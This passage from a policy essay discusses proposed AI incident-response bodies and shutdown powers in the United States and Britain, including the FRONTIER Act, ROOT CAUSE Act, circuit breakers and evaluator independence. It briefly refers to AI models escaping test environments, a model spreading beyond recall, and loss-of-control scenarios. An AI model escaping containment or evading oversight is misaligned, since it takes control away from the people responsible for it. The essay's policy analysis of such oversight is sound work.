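Supporters can answer by separating the decision to stop a model from the decision to restart it. Wilkinson and colleagues want shutdown procedures and automatic "circuit breakers" in place before a crisis, so that software or an engineer on duty stops the model. The public body would then decide whether the model may restart. The model has to be stopped within minutes, but a restart can usually wait some days. That wait would cost the company money without adding to the danger. Even the judge in Anthropic's draft need not cause much delay, since American federal courts can issue temporary orders on the day of a request. The longer delay is the 72 hours before Commerce hears anything.

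The need for speed is also a reason to prepare early. Mengesha and colleagues rated most of the actions as ones that governments could not carry out in time without preparation. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI argue that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI will take years to build, so starting once such AI exists would be too late. But even a response body prepared early would not help with a model that spreads beyond recall within an hour. If that is the main danger, money is better spent on prevention than on any response body.

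### Whose evidence and whose experts

Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies hold most of the data on what their models can do and how they fail. The companies also employ many of the people who can interpret that data. A subpoena can provide access to the data but not the expertise to understand it. An official without the skills of METR's researchers would have learned little from the records of the July breach.

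The NTSB partly solves this problem by inviting the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer to supply engineers to an investigation, while keeping the analysis and conclusions for itself. Critics have long complained that this gives companies too much influence over inquiries into their own products. An AI investigator would probably have to accept some of that risk in its first years, but could reduce it by borrowing experts from rival companies and universities. A bill introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act would create a pilot scheme to recruit such experts into CISA.

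Evidence can also disappear before an investigator arrives. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records after a crash. Server logs are easier to lose, because a company may delete them on a routine schedule without meaning to hide anything. Preserving data, as GovAI recommends, would cost little, and every other kind of investigation depends on it.

### Idle, captured or dismissed

Standing bodies with nothing to do tend to lose staff, and an AI incident-response body would lose them to companies that pay far more. Idleness is less of a problem for investigators than for an emergency unit, because a body that examined near misses would have had plenty of work in 2026, judging by the cases METR has documented. The bigger risk may be too many reports. If every escape from a test environment counted as a near miss, officials would need a quick way to sort them, much like the two-stage response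 to disease clusters.

An emergency unit would need drills, as Wasil and colleagues recommend. Combining it with the investigators would be better still, because the people on call for a crisis would then spend their ordinary weeks learning how models fail. But companies might confide less in investigators whose colleagues can shut them down.

Inspectors who spend years inside one company may also come to see things its way, so the American nuclear regulator normally moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most. Outside evaluators have a more direct conflict if the companies pay them. Anthropic's draft would allow payment that doesn't affect their independence, but it is hard to prove whether a payment does. As a modest check, the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the evaluators remain independent.

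The government can also weaken a body through its control over whoever runs it. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary would have no fixed term, Senate confirmation or separate budget, and would serve at the pleasure of the Secretary of Commerce. Establishing the office by statute would protect it from the fate of the Cyber Safety Review Board, but would not protect the under secretary from dismissal.

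### A power to switch off models

Officials with the power to stop a dangerous model could also use that power to punish a company that had annoyed the government. The FRONTIER Act includes some good safeguards against this. The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, the company would get an expedited hearing at which the government had to prove its case, and the order would have to end once the risk had passed. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

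Making Commerce the only agency with this power reduces the number of officials who could abuse it, but nobody else could act if the Secretary was mistaken, absent or reluctant. The renewal rules are a weaker safeguard. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model out of use for 135 days, and the same Secretary could then renew the order by making a new finding. Presidents have repeatedly extended emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, which lets them do so with a signature. The Cato Institute's advice to write the limits before the crisis applies here, and requiring Congress or a judge to approve each renewal would be a stronger limit than the bill now has.

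The high threshold protects against abuse, but it would also have made the power useless in July. Lowering it for the whole power would be dangerous. A better compromise is to let officials use a weaker power at a low threshold, such as delaying a restart for three days, and to keep the 90-day suspension for catastrophes. A bad decision at the low threshold would delay a company without ruining it.

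The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Few proposals attach a consequence to an official's lateness, as this one does. The rule protects companies from endless delay, but an agency with too few reviewers would in effect approve dangerous models by missing the deadline.

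### Whether existing agencies would do

The July breach was a hack, and the United States already has the FBI to investigate hacks and CISA to help defend against them. Adding a few AI specialists to CISA would be quicker than founding an agency, and the ROOT CAUSE Act reflects that reasoning.

The ratings by Mengesha and colleagues support this for some emergencies. Existing institutions could do part of what the biological and cyber scenarios required, but much less of what loss of control required. CISA can warn a hospital about an attack, but it can't order an AI company to pause a training run. The agency also lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and senators were still trying to protect its staffing and funding in November 2026.

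Britain has a similar gap. The government tested all 23 of its national emergency response capabilities in 2026, and for the first time had a team look for flaws in the results. Yet its main risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and treats AI as something that gradually worsens other dangers. Mengesha and colleagues think this excludes by definition the sudden events AI might cause. Adding a few AI scenarios to the next test would be a cheap way to find out which existing agencies could cope with them.

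### Bills before Congress in December 2026

In September, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections, and Lori Trahan, his Democratic co-author, began rewriting the bill.

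Trahan published a summary of the changes on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that stronger state laws would survive, so New York could keep and add to its 72-hour rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the new version would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. That power is close to the earlier intervention Fathom had asked for. At the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text, so outsiders could not check whether the office would have a budget, a readiness date or a time limit for acting on reports.

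*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. If the ROOT CAUSE Act and Moran's bill haven't become law when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, they will lapse, like all other pending bills, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Another Democrat, Pramila Jayapal, has outlined a plan to make AI companies obtain federal charters, under which government inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

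More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction. It would use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. The caucus has no legal powers, so it can't make a company answer its questions, but its members can start calling their contacts the day an incident happens.
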